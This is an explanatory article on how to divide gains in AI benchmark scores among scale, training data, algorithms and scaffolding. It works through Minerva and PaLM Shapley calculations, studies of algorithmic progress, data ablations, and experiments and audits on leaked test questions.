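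A scaffold can also fit the test too closely. If its designer repeatedly runs it, looks at the failures and changes a rule, the scaffold ends up containing fixes for those particular questions. Epoch warns that customising the harness for each model carries this risk. The remedy is to develop the scaffold on some questions and score it on others. In the study of scaffolds built by stronger models, the builders' best scores on their 195 sample questions were on average only 2.1 points higher than the scores on the full set, so overfitting explains little of the gain there. Many public results have no such check. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* accepts self-reported ARC-AGI-3 scores on the public games, which developers could study while building their scaffolds.

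Scaffolding can lower a model's score as well as raise it. When Qian and colleagues had five builder models write scaffolds for Gemini 3.5 Flash, its average score rose from 76.1% to 87.1%, but each builder's scaffolds lowered its average score on at least one of the four tests. The losses were mostly on tests where Gemini already did well. A scaffold that helped an old model can therefore lower its successor's score, and a tester who keeps the old scaffold for consistency may underestimate the gain.

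## Changing one factor at a time, and what to do when factors interact

Researchers can't change a trained model's size or training text as they can its prompt, so they compare separate models that are alike in other respects. They may compare several sizes from one family, or one base model with and without further training, as in the retest of nine reasoning models that all started from R1-Distill 1.5B.

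*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced MATH, the collection of competition problems from which MATH-500 comes, and compared four sizes of GPT-2 on it. All four models received the same extra training on mathematics. The smallest, with 0.1 billion parameters, solved 5.4% of the problems, and the largest, with 1.5 billion, solved 6.9%. Since only the size changed, scale is the obvious explanation for the difference.

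They also report that the smallest GPT-2 model roughly matched a version of GPT-3 that was 130 times larger but lacked the extra mathematics training. GPT-2 and GPT-3 differ in other ways too, so this is weaker evidence of what that training contributed.

### PaLM and Minerva at two sizes

Google's Minerva models allow both kinds of comparison at once. The developers took the general language models PaLM 8B, 62B and 540B, named for their billions of parameters, and trained each one further on scientific papers and mathematical web pages. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) reports these scores on MATH, with one answer per problem.

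| | 8B | 540B | Effect of scale (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 1.5% | 8.8% | 7.3 |
| Minerva | 14.1% | 33.6% | 19.5 |
| Effect of technical data (points) | 12.6 | 24.8 | |

The score rises by 32.1 points from PaLM 8B to Minerva 540B. If we change scale first, it adds 7.3 points and the training data then adds 24.8. If we change the data first, it adds 12.6 points and scale then adds 19.5. Both calculations use the same four scores, but scale accounts for 23% of the gain in the first and 61% in the second.

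The accounts differ because the factors interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the level of the other. If the effects simply added up, Minerva 540B would score 1.5 + 7.3 + 12.6 = 21.4%. The interaction is the difference between its actual score and this sum:

33.6 − 21.4 = 12.2 points

The test has 5,000 problems, so the standard error of the interaction is about one point, and luck with the questions can't explain the interaction. A plausible explanation is that a larger model learns more from the same technical text.

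### Averaging over both orders

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, is a way to divide a joint result among the factors that produced it. It averages each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could come:

scale: (7.3 + 19.5)/2 = 13.4 points

data: (12.6 + 24.8)/2 = 18.7 points

The shares add up to the full 32.1 points. With two factors, each factor's share is its effect when changed first plus half of the interaction.

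Splitting the interaction equally is a convention. No experiment could show that 6.1 of the 12.2 points belong to scale, because those points appear only when both changes are present. The average is also of little use for decisions. Someone considering technical training for PaLM 8B needs to know that the gain is 12.6 points for that model, and someone with PaLM 540B needs to know that it is 24.8.

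Even the sign of an interaction can depend on the unit. Increasing model size adds 1.85 logits if it is the first change and 1.13 if it is the second. Together, the two changes add more than the sum of their separate gains in percentage points, but less in logits. The Shapley shares are more stable here, with size getting about 42% of the gain in either unit.

The choice of test matters more. The next table repeats the calculation, in percentage points, for GSM8K (school math word problems) and for the science and mathematics questions in MMLU.

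| Test | Scale, first or second | Data, first or second | Interaction | Shapley value, scale | Shapley value, data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 7.3 or 19.5 | 12.6 or 24.8 | +12.2 | 13.4 | 18.7 |
| GSM8K | 52.4 or 42.6 | 12.1 or 2.3 | −9.8 | 47.5 | 7.2 |
| MMLU (science and mathematics) | 36.7 or 28.3 | 13.6 or 5.2 | −8.4 | 32.5 | 9.4 |

On GSM8K, scale accounts for 87% of the gain, and technical data adds little to the largest model's score. Of the three tests, MATH is the only one on which Minerva improved mainly because of its data.

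### Majority voting as a third factor

Lewkowycz and colleagues also had Minerva 540B attempt each MATH problem 64 times and graded only its most frequent answer. This majority voting raised the score from 33.6% to 50.3%, an elicitation gain of 16.7 points. Minerva 8B gained only 11.3 points, even with 256 attempts per problem, so voting also interacts with scale.

Three factors with two levels each require eight scores, and the Shapley value averages each factor's effect over the six orders in which the factors can be changed. Lewkowycz and colleagues don't report PaLM's MATH scores with voting, so two of the eight are missing. Adding voting last raises the score by 16.7 points, but nobody can calculate voting's Shapley value from the published scores.

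*Investigating LLM's Problem Solving Capability* (2026), a paper on engineering questions, attributes Minerva's gains largely to chain-of-thought prompting and to choosing among sampled answers. This doesn't fit the MATH results, where the 540B model gained 24.8 points from further technical training before any voting among sampled answers. It fits GSM8K better, where voting raised PaLM 540B's score from 56.5% to 74.4% in earlier work and Minerva 540B's from 58.8% to 78.5%. On that test, voting adds 17.9 points without the technical training and 19.7 with it, while the training adds only 2.3 points without voting and 4.1 with it.

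### What else differed between PaLM and Minerva

The "data" effect includes extra training compute. Minerva 540B trained on 26 billion more tokens than PaLM 540B, and this extra training took about 8.4 × 10²² FLOP by the 6 × N × D rule. A cleaner comparison would train PaLM on the same number of extra tokens of general text, but the paper has no such model. Extra compute probably explains little of the 24.8-point gain, because increasing PaLM's parameters 63-fold added only 7.3 points.

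The gains of 12.6 and 24.8 points also came from different amounts of technical training. Minerva 8B trained on 164 billion tokens, about four passes through the technical text, while Minerva 540B did not complete one pass. The larger model gained more from fewer tokens, so with equal training the interaction might well be larger than 12.2 points.

Leaked test questions are another possible explanation. The researchers ran three checks for memorisation, all on Minerva 62B:

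- They took 100 problems that the model solved with high agreement among its attempts and searched the mathematical web pages for similar text. None of the 250 closest matches contained one of these problems.
- They changed the wording or the numbers in 20 problems that the model had solved. Its accuracy showed no clear preference for the original versions.
- They discarded answers that closely resembled the official solutions and recalculated the majority vote. The score held up even when they removed answers with fairly low similarity.

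These results make it unlikely that memorised solutions explain most of the gain. But a test on only 20 altered problems could miss a modest effect, and the search covered neither the scientific papers nor PaLM's original training text. The researchers also did not repeat the checks on the 540B model, which may have memorised more.

### The 2021 forecast for MATH

Hendrycks and colleagues extended their GPT-2 trend in a straight line against the logarithm of model size and projected 40% on MATH at about 10³⁵ parameters. They therefore concluded that scaling alone was impractical and that large improvements would need new algorithms. Fifteen months later, Minerva 62B scored 43.4% with majority voting.

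The forecast for scaling alone was close to PaLM 540B's actual score of 8.8%. The GPT-2 trend adds about 1.3 points for each tenfold increase in parameters, which gives about 10% at 540 billion. The agreement may be partly luck, because the GPT-2 models were fine-tuned on MATH problems, while PaLM had only four examples in its prompt.

Scale had a much larger effect in models with Minerva's training, at about 11 points for each tenfold increase. The GPT-2 models had also seen extra mathematics, so the steeper trend probably comes from both the starting models and the kind of text. A trend measured on one generation of models can therefore badly underestimate the effect of scale on the next.

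The effect of prompting also changed. In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues found that models scored lower when they wrote out a solution before answering. Minerva wrote out its solutions, and step-by-step reasoning later became standard practice. Someone who tested this technique only on the 2021 models could have wrongly dismissed it.

### Decomposing a decade of algorithmic progress

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates the gains from better training algorithms by fitting a scaling law to about 231 models. Its equation lets the effective amounts of parameters and data grow each year even if the real amounts don't. The paper estimates that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. Extended from 2014 to 2023, that rate corresponds to a 22,000-fold compute-equivalent gain, while actual compute grew about a millionfold.

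The equation is nonlinear, so they used Shapley values to divide the improvement. For the step from a 2012 recurrent network (a design that reads text one token at a time) to GPT-3, they attributed 81% of the improvement to larger models and more data, and 19% to better algorithms. The algorithms' share ranged from 5% to 41% over the 12 pairs of models they compared. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) had mostly found shares of 25% to 70% in image recognition.

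Unlike the Minerva calculation, these Shapley values come from a fitted equation, not from models trained in every combination. The researchers warn that they never directly observed a gain as large as 10,000-fold, and that some innovations may help only at certain scales.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, used new training runs to look for the gain. They started with a small modern Transformer, the type of network behind current language models, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the altered model needed to reach the same loss.

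| Modern component | Compute-equivalent gain over the older version |
|---|---|
| Activation function (the nonlinear step in each layer) | 1.17× |
| Method of encoding word order | 1.44× |
| Rescaling values before each block instead of after it | 1.87× |
| Optimiser (the rule for adjusting parameters) | 1.67× |
| Learning-rate schedule | Under 1.05× |

Multiplying the separate efficiency gains overstated the combined gain. For the main changes made to the Transformer since 2017, the product is 3.55×, but the modern model was only 1.33 times as efficient as one with all of those changes reverted. For the whole step to the modern model from an LSTM, the leading recurrent design before the Transformer, the product is 21.7× and the measured gain is 7.9×.

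Removing one component from a finished system measures the effect of adding that component last. If components work best together, each removal also destroys part of what the others contribute, so the losses add up to more than the total gain. This happens on MATH, where the two effects measured last add up to 44.3 points but the whole gain is 32.1. The size of the overlap among the Transformer components is uncertain, though, because the 1.33× comes from fitted curves, while individual training runs give 2.7×, much closer to 3.55×.

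### Two changes that help more at larger scale

Gains below tenfold fall far short of 22,000-fold, so Gundlach and colleagues tested whether algorithms help more as compute grows. They trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of small sizes and fitted the usual scaling law, L(C) = c / C^γ + h, to each design, with the loss floor h set at 1.9. The exponent γ was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the Transformer's loss falls faster and its advantage widens as compute grows. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach one loss target and 29 times as much to reach a stricter one. Reverting the newer components hardly changed the Transformer's exponent, which suggests their benefit is about the same at every scale.

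The other scale-dependent change is in how developers divide compute between parameters and training tokens. An influential 2020 scaling law, by Kaplan and others, favoured larger models with relatively few tokens. The 2022 "Chinchilla" law increases parameters and tokens in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues used the formulas to calculate the benefit of switching from the first law to the second, but note that they don't know which one many developers followed.

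They then extrapolated the gains to the compute of notable models in 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP.

| Change | Estimated gain at 2023 compute |
|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, with the 2020 allocation rule | 352× |
| 2020 rule to Chinchilla rule | 3.7× |
| Changes treated as independent of scale | 2.6× |
| All together | About 3,360× |

Because these gains multiply, the researchers compare their logarithms. On that scale, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (Tillman, 2026), an essay for the research group Forethought, shows how much of such a gain depends on growing compute. Based on figures in an earlier version of the Gundlach paper, efficiency rose 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025 as compute grew, but would have risen only 155-fold with compute fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP.

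The measured rate of progress therefore depends on the algorithm chosen as the reference. Suppose a company discovers nothing new but trains a larger model every year with the same modern design, a mixture-of-experts Transformer, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Its efficiency relative to an LSTM still grows by about 63% a year, because the LSTM falls further behind as compute increases. But it stays about twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer, so the growth rate measured against that reference is zero.

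### Objections and later estimates

The extrapolation is the weakest part of the argument. Anson Ho, the first author of the 2024 study, points out in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that it extends about five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by up to 25% either way, keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the total, so that finding is more reliable than the total itself. But it depends on the curves keeping their shape at larger scales and on better tuning not helping the LSTM catch up.

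Mixture-of-experts may be a third scale-dependent change. Gundlach and colleagues took a constant twofold gain from the literature, but Tillman cites two studies with higher estimates, one of sevenfold at 10²² FLOP and the other of 20-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP. Although these estimates differ, the gain grows with compute in both studies.

Ho also reports a serious criticism of his 2024 estimate. The equation assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms at any given time. If developers with more compute also have better algorithms, the equation can't separate the two effects, and Parker Whitfill has argued that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower. Ho currently guesses that training improvements of all kinds, including post-training, reduce the compute needed about tenfold a year, with an 80% range of twofold to 50-fold.

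Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an algorithm. Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that better data produced most of the efficiency gains that people credit to algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same text, so their experiments can't test this.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took a public model recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained small models with all 49 combinations. They also ran separate compute comparisons of up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Measured by scores on ten fairly easy tests, the newer text gave a 12-fold compute-equivalent gain and the newer recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain.

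Patel and Han consider the two gains mostly independent, because adding a recipe effect to a text effect explains 88% of the variation in the 49 scores. Their compute figures suggest more overlap. The separate gains multiply to about 44-fold, but the joint improvement of 1.57-fold a year compounds to only about 15-fold over six years. The effects on scores can add up even when the compute gains don't multiply, because the two measures agree only if scores rise in the same straight line with log compute for every combination of recipe and text.

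They also expect careful text selection to matter less for larger models, while some recipe changes may matter more. The ranking of the 12-fold and 3.7-fold gains could therefore reverse at frontier scale.

### What a full factorial design would need

A full factorial design tests every combination of the factors, as Patel and Han did for recipes and text. For the physics example, it would cover two levels of compute, two collections of text, two post-training methods and two sets of test conditions, which makes 16 scores. The company would need four pre-training runs, two of them at the 2026 scale. Comparing old and new training algorithms as well would raise the number of large runs to four, and also comparing training with and without leaked questions would raise it to eight. Using three seeds for each would bring the total to 24.

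Each combination would also need its own tuning, because a badly tuned old algorithm is a weak baseline. Gundlach and colleagues note that the gap between two well-known optimisers shrinks with the right settings, and that thorough tuning becomes infeasible for much larger models.

Some combinations may be impossible or uninformative. The 2024 text collection might not contain the 10 trillion tokens that the larger run needs. Reinforcement learning might do almost nothing for the 2024 model, because the method needs successful attempts to reward and that model may produce too few. The resulting near-zero score would reflect a real interaction, but it would make the average over all orders hard to interpret.

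No developer has published a full factorial design for a frontier model. Cost is probably one reason, since repeating even a single large run is expensive. Publishing the results would also reveal which parts of the developer's recipe matter most. A developer choosing its next model mainly needs to know what a change adds to its current system, which it can estimate from far fewer runs.

A smaller design would need no new pre-training. The physics company could apply both post-training methods to its 2024 and 2026 base models and test each resulting model under both sets of conditions. Those eight scores would separate the effects of post-training and elicitation from the rest of the gain, but compute and training text would still be confounded with each other.

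## Training with and without the suspected data

In the physics example, a data ablation could measure how the textbooks affect the score. Researchers train two models that differ only in whether their training text includes the suspected data, then compare their scores. These models are usually much smaller than the one in question. The same design can measure the effect of leakage if researchers deliberately add test questions to one model's training text.

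### What has to match

Researchers usually replace the textbooks with other text and keep the number of tokens fixed, so that scale doesn't affect the comparison. The result therefore measures the effect of the textbooks relative to the replacement text.

The order of the text matters too, because models tend to retain text from late in training better than text from early in training. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) describes a compact version of the design that starts from one small public model, Pythia-160M. For each training seed, it pairs a run that includes planted test items with a clean run matched in updates, tokens and random ordering.

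Copies of the suspected data may also remain elsewhere in the corpus. Before inserting test questions into a web corpus for *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) deleted 7,540 documents that already matched the text to be inserted, because these would have made their count of copies wrong.

The choice of learning rate can decide which dataset gives the better result, even when both runs use the same rate. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained a 125-million-parameter model on a public web corpus and on a version with stricter removal of duplicates. The original corpus gave better results at one common learning rate, but the stricter version did at a slightly higher one. They argue that researchers should compare each corpus's best result after tuning, since a developer would tune the final model anyway.

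Finally, each version needs to be trained with several seeds. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) trained 1,050 models on 25 open text collections, at 14 sizes up to 1 billion parameters and with three seeds each. At the largest size, the standard deviation between seeds was as high as 2 points for some collections on most tests. With that much variation, the earlier formula for the number of training runs gives about 16 per version to detect a 2-point effect and four to detect a 4-point effect.

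### Code, mathematics and reasoning text

Many developers believe that training on code improves a model's reasoning in general. Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, tested this with a corpus of about 10 trillion tokens, sorted into seven kinds of text. They trained mixture-of-experts models on the whole corpus and on a version that replaced the code with proportionally more of everything else.

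The model trained with code was much better at programming but scored 14.38% lower on average on mathematics tests. In a second experiment, the researchers kept the amount of mathematical text fixed but replaced part of it with highly structured examples, which set out goals, cases and derivations step by step. The table shows both effects on six tests. The figures appear to be relative changes, so a fall from 10% to 9% of problems solved would count as −10%.

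| Mathematics test | Effect of including code | Effect of more structured examples |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | +0.4% | −6.3% |
| CMath | −3% | −2.0% |
| MathBench | −10.2% | +14.5% |
| CollegeMath | −12.5% | +30.1% |
| MATH | −22.6% | +23.2% |
| OlympiadBench | −47.2% | +47.8% |

The model without code also trained on more mathematics, because mathematical text was part of what replaced the code. If code had made up 20% of the corpus and mathematics 10%, removing the code would have raised mathematics to 12.5%, a quarter more than before. The experiment therefore can't separate any harm code does to mathematical ability from the benefit of the text that replaced it, so Zhao and colleagues describe their results as substitution effects under a fixed budget.

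The definition of code also matters. Aryabumi and colleagues (2025) found that a corpus with about 25% code gave the best overall performance, but they counted web formats such as HTML and Markdown as code. Zhao and colleagues removed only standalone programs and kept text that mixes code with explanations. They suspect that this mixed text produced part of the gains that earlier researchers credited to code. If so, the two findings are compatible, though a training run without the mixed text would test the explanation more directly.

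They also removed the mathematical text while keeping the code. Including mathematics improved results on two competitive programming tests by 37% and 11%, but lowered results by 17% on a test of predicting what a program does. The same general pattern appeared in ordinary models of 1 billion and 5 billion parameters.

The structured examples were also about five times as long as the comparison texts and contained more derivation steps. The researchers had chosen them with a classifier they trained to recognise code. The structure may have helped, but so may the length or the more complete solutions. Comparing the structured examples with equally long, less structured solutions would help to separate these explanations.

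Mid-training, a stage near the end of pre-training that uses a smaller collection of high-quality text, is even harder to ablate cleanly. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an openly documented model, lists the contents of the model's 100-billion-token mid-training mix. More than 8% of the mix is synthetic reasoning text, including reasoning traces from other models such as Google's Gemini, and the mix also contains instruction data. A run without the whole mix would remove the reasoning text, the instruction data and the other models' outputs together, so it would not show which of them produced a gain.

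An effect measured after pre-training may also disappear with further training. To check for this, *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025) pre-trains one model without reasoning data and three with different collections of it, then continues with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. If the model without the data caught up, a developer could have reached the same final result by adding the data later.

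### Planting test questions on purpose

Researchers measure leakage by inserting a known number of copies of test questions into clean text. The resulting dose-response curve relates the size of a leak to the change in score.

In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) mixed questions from seven multiple-choice tests and divided them into groups. They left one group of 10,000 questions out of the training text and inserted the others between 4 and 144 times. Because the seen and unseen questions came from the same tests, the difference in one model's accuracy between them measures the effect of the leak without a second training run. The table shows accuracy for models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, the compute-optimal ratio under the Chinchilla scaling law.

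| Model size (parameters) | Unseen questions | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 96.5% |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 95.5% |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 95.4% |

Including four copies of a test question in the training data adds 6 points to the smallest model's score and almost 16 to the largest's, so the effect of leakage depends on scale. Between the 124-million-parameter and 1.6-billion-parameter models, the score rises by 19.5 points on questions with four copies but by only 9.8 points on unseen questions.

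This shortcut works only if seeing one question doesn't help with another. Bordt and colleagues found near-duplicate questions in all the tests they used and filtered them out. The *Hubble* experiments give more direct evidence. Wei and colleagues trained matched models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters with and without planted text, and chose at random which test items to plant and how often, from zero to 256 times. In models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy raised accuracy on three of the tests. On unplanted items from the same tests, the models with planted text did no better than the clean ones, apart from small gains on two tests.

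A leak can even lower a score when the test uses a different format from the leaked questions. Wei and colleagues planted multiple-choice questions from WinoGrande, a test of common-sense language understanding, in training data and then tested the models in a fill-in-the-blank form. Accuracy fell as the number of copies rose. A tester who changes the format may therefore miss a leak whose benefit would be obvious in the original format.

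### When the model has to write out the solution

A faint memory of a multiple-choice question can be enough to tip the choice between four options, but a model writing out a solution has to stay on track for hundreds of tokens. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) studied contamination with written solutions in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, using the MATH test problems. They trained models of 34 million to 344 million parameters on web text containing 0 to 3,162 copies of the whole test set, with a separate model for each combination of size and number of copies.

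With zero to ten copies, the models solved almost nothing. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to near the maximum. But the models had learned no mathematics. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, accuracy fell to roughly zero, even for models that had seen 316 copies.

Their claim that a leak can be worth more than infinite compute needs more caution, because it rests on an extrapolation from five very small models. They fitted a scaling law to the clean models' loss on the official solutions and estimated that no amount of compute would bring it below 3.594. Almost every model trained on even one copy had a lower loss than that, but one copy made no visible difference to the number of problems solved.

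The effect of further training depended on the size of the leak:

- Training on more fresh text weakened it. For heavily contaminated models, the loss on the test solutions rose as clean text accumulated, while for clean models it fell.
- Fine-tuning on MATH's separate training problems reduced the test loss for models that had seen fewer than ten copies, and increased it for models that had seen more. The contaminated models were learning to handle new problems but forgetting the old solutions faster.

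Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that a drop in the test score after fine-tuning on legitimate data could be a sign of an earlier leak, though a weak one, because fine-tuning can lower scores for other reasons. They also note that *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) found that test scores improved after such fine-tuning. That experiment leaked five copies of two test sets early in continued pre-training and then trained on more than 23 billion further tokens, so its models probably had less memorised text to lose.

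Random sampling makes it harder for a model to recite a memorised solution, because one wrong token can stop it from reproducing the rest. If a model has a 99% chance of reproducing each token, it completes a 100-token solution 37% of the time and a 400-token solution 2% of the time. At a temperature of zero, with no random draws, it can recite much longer solutions. In the experiment, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of lightly contaminated models but cut those of heavily contaminated ones by a factor of up to 40.

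Schaeffer and colleagues call high temperature a "truth serum" for memorised answers. It may well work for small models that can't do the mathematics at all. But a frontier model could fail to reproduce the exact wording of a solution at high temperature and still work out the answer, so the test might miss a leak that had helped it. None of the models in this study were good enough at mathematics to show how memory and reasoning combine.

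### Why the same leak can matter a lot or not at all

Bordt and colleagues found that the effect of leakage can vanish, although the results above suggest that it is a serious threat to any test available online. They trained a 124-million-parameter model on up to 15 times the Chinchilla amount of text. Including 12 copies of a question raised accuracy by 18 points at twice the Chinchilla amount, but had no detectable effect at 15 times. In another run, they planted all the copies early and then trained on clean text for five times the Chinchilla amount. By the end, even questions the model had seen 144 times gave it no advantage.

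The test was repeated on OLMo-7B, a fully open model with 7 billion parameters. Adding four copies of each of four test sets partway through pre-training raised accuracy by an average of 17 percentage points. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain had disappeared, leaving about 2 points.

Part of the explanation is weight decay, a standard setting that shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step. If γ is the learning rate and λ the decay setting, the direct contribution of an earlier update shrinks by this factor after T steps:

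(1 − γ₁λ) × (1 − γ₂λ) × … × (1 − γ_Tλ)

With a learning rate of γ = 0.0003 and weight decay of λ = 0.1, about 5% of an update remains after 100,000 steps. The models in the experiments forgot faster. Bordt and colleagues used the formula to estimate that Llama 3 405B has probably forgotten the first 10% of its training data. They call this a heuristic because an early update can also influence later ones.

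*The Contamination Paradox* proposes an explanation for both sets of results. How much of a test a model memorises depends on its capacity (its number of parameters) and its incentive (how much memorising the test would reduce its training loss). The incentive depends on the dose, the share of the training text made up of test questions.

The dose of test data varies greatly between these experiments. The MATH test set has about 1.4 million tokens, so 100 copies equal about 2% of the text that Schaeffer and colleagues' largest model trained on. One copy in the 15 trillion tokens used for Llama 3 70B would be about one ten-millionth of the text, and reaching 2% would take more than 200,000 copies. However, a larger model needs a smaller dose to memorise the same material.

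The explanation fits the *Hubble* models, which memorised planted text less when it was diluted in 500 billion tokens instead of 100 billion. But memorisation also depends on timing, not only on dose and capacity. In other runs, Wei and colleagues kept the amount of planted text and the length of training the same and changed only when the text appeared. A model trained on the text in the first quarter of the run had not retained it by the end, while a model trained on it in the last quarter retained more than one trained on it throughout.

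The reassuring results therefore apply mainly to leaks early in a long pre-training run. Mid-training and fine-tuning sets are much smaller and are used last. One copy of MATH makes up a 150 times larger share of a 100-billion-token mid-training mix than of a 15-trillion-token pre-training set, and much less training follows to weaken its effect.

### Estimating influence without retraining

Researchers can't run a separate ablation for every document in a corpus, so they use influence estimates. These are meant to approximate, from a trained model, how its loss on a test question would change if a particular document had more or less weight in training.

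The simplest version considers a single training step. Let g_test be the gradient of the loss on the test question, a list of numbers that shows how the loss responds to each parameter, and let g_doc be the gradient for the document. With learning rate η, one step on the document changes the test loss by approximately:

−η (g_test · g_doc) + (η²/2) g_docᵀ H g_doc

The dot product in the first term is large when the document and the question push the parameters in the same direction. H describes the curvature of the test loss. Many influence estimates use the first term or an elaboration of it, because calculating the curvature for billions of parameters takes a great deal of computation.

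For example, suppose a model has two parameters, g_test is (3, 1) and g_doc is (2, 0). The dot product is 6, so a step with η = 0.01 should lower the test loss by 0.06. If the curvature along the first parameter is 4, the second term adds only 0.0008. With η = 1, however, the first term is −6 and the second is +8, so training on the document would raise the loss by 2 despite the positive dot product.

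Wang and colleagues used this formula to explain why a small change in learning rate can reverse the ranking of two corpora. They then trained small models with a tiny learning rate, so that the first term dominated. Across 23 collections of text, the ranking from a 125-million-parameter model correlated above 0.95 with the ranking from tuned 1-billion-parameter models. This result is encouraging for first-order estimates, but the researchers still trained a model on every collection and ranked whole corpora instead of single documents.

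The effect of a single document is much harder to estimate. An estimate for one training step leaves out everything the model learns or forgets afterwards. Bordt and colleagues measured the effect of leaked questions by retraining, partly to avoid the approximation errors that earlier researchers had found in influence estimates for large models. Their results also suggest that there may be no individual influence left to estimate if adding or removing a question makes no difference to a heavily trained model's answer to it.

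### Whether small ablations predict large models

Developers routinely use small models to choose their training text. The *DataDecide* models can be used to check how well this works, because they include small and large models trained on each collection of text. For each pair of collections, Magnusson and colleagues predicted that the one with the better score at 150 million parameters would also score better at 1 billion. They were right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. None of eight methods based on scaling laws did better for the same compute.

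Small models often score close to chance, which hides real differences between collections. Measuring the probability that the model gives to the correct answer helps reveal them. With this measure, Magnusson and colleagues could predict more than 80% of comparisons on five tests, including MMLU and two programming tests, using 0.01% of the large runs' compute.

Attribution requires knowing how much a data collection improves a model, which is harder to predict than which collection is better. *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested fine-tuning collections on models of 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. One collection scored 2.8 points below another on the smaller model but 2.5 points above it on the larger one. Among the five collections with published scores, the gap between best and worst shrank from 7.4 points on the smaller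 model to 2.7 on the larger. Effects can also grow with model size, as the effect of Minerva's technical text did on MATH.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, explain when small runs can be trusted. They fitted scaling laws to models of 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested the predictions at 268 million. They found no usable law with 4 or 16 combinations of training settings at each size, but an accurate one with 256. Small models are very sensitive to their settings, so a difference between two of them may reflect poor tuning.

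Even well-tuned scaling laws are unreliable far beyond the data they were fitted to. Estimates of the loss floor varied widely between sets of runs, which is another reason to doubt the "infinite compute" comparison for a leaked copy of MATH.

Lourie and colleagues recommend small experiments for testing changes to a model's design, such as where to rescale values within a layer, but are much more doubtful about using them to test changes to the data. When the training text stays fixed, models with the same pre-training loss tend to have the same abilities, so a small model's loss is a useful guide. Loss is less informative when the text changes. A corpus with more code, for example, may give a lower training loss simply because code is more predictable than prose. Researchers then have to predict test scores directly, and those often scale irregularly.

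This is consistent with the 80% success rate, given the differences in model size. Going from 150 million to 1 billion parameters is less than a sevenfold increase, while the largest models are hundreds of times bigger than a 1-billion-parameter model. Small ablations are good evidence about which data is worth trying at the next size up, but weak evidence about how many points that data adds to a frontier model's score.

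### Applying the results to a closed model

An ablation measures the effect of data within one training recipe. If the physics company trained two 1-billion-parameter models, one with the textbooks and one without, and the one with textbooks solved 5 more problems, it would know that the textbooks can help a model of that size trained on that mixture of text. But its 2026 model might have learned the same physics from the newer web crawl, in which case the textbooks contributed little to that model's performance.

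Outsiders know even less about the company's training. They could plant the 100 physics problems in an open model's training text and measure how its score changes with the number of copies. But to apply that result to the company's model, they would need to know how many copies its training text contained, when the model saw them and how much training followed. In the experiments on multiple-choice tests, four copies of a question raised one model's score by almost 16 points. In OLMo-7B, the gain was 17 points at first and about 2 after further training. Outsiders can't tell from a closed model's score of 71 which of these cases applies, or whether its training text contained the problems at all.

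## Auditing a model for leaked test questions

A contamination audit checks whether a model's training text contained a test's questions or close copies of them. The physics company could search its training text for the 100 problems. Outsiders who have only the model's parameters, or only an interface that returns answers, must infer what the model was trained on from its behaviour. Neither audit alone shows that a leaked question raised the score.

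### Matching the words

The simplest search of a corpus looks for shared strings. The auditor lists every 13-gram, or run of 13 consecutive words, in a test question, searches the training text for them, and flags the question if any appear. OpenAI used this method for GPT-3, but for GPT-4 it looked for shared strings of 50 characters.

The sentence "A 2 kg block slides down a frictionless plane inclined at 30 degrees" is 13 words long and could open dozens of different textbook problems, so a match in the training data may not mean that the test question leaked. Changing "block" to "crate" or translating the sentence removes the match, although the problem is the same. *CleanScore* (2026), a paper on auditing benchmarks, cites a 2023 experiment in which rephrased and translated test items got past n-gram filters, and a 13-billion-parameter model trained on them matched far larger models.

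Even verbatim copies of test questions sometimes remain in training data. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, an openly documented model. Its reinforcement learning data contained word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of 1,000 logic puzzles. The Olmo team has since fixed the error.

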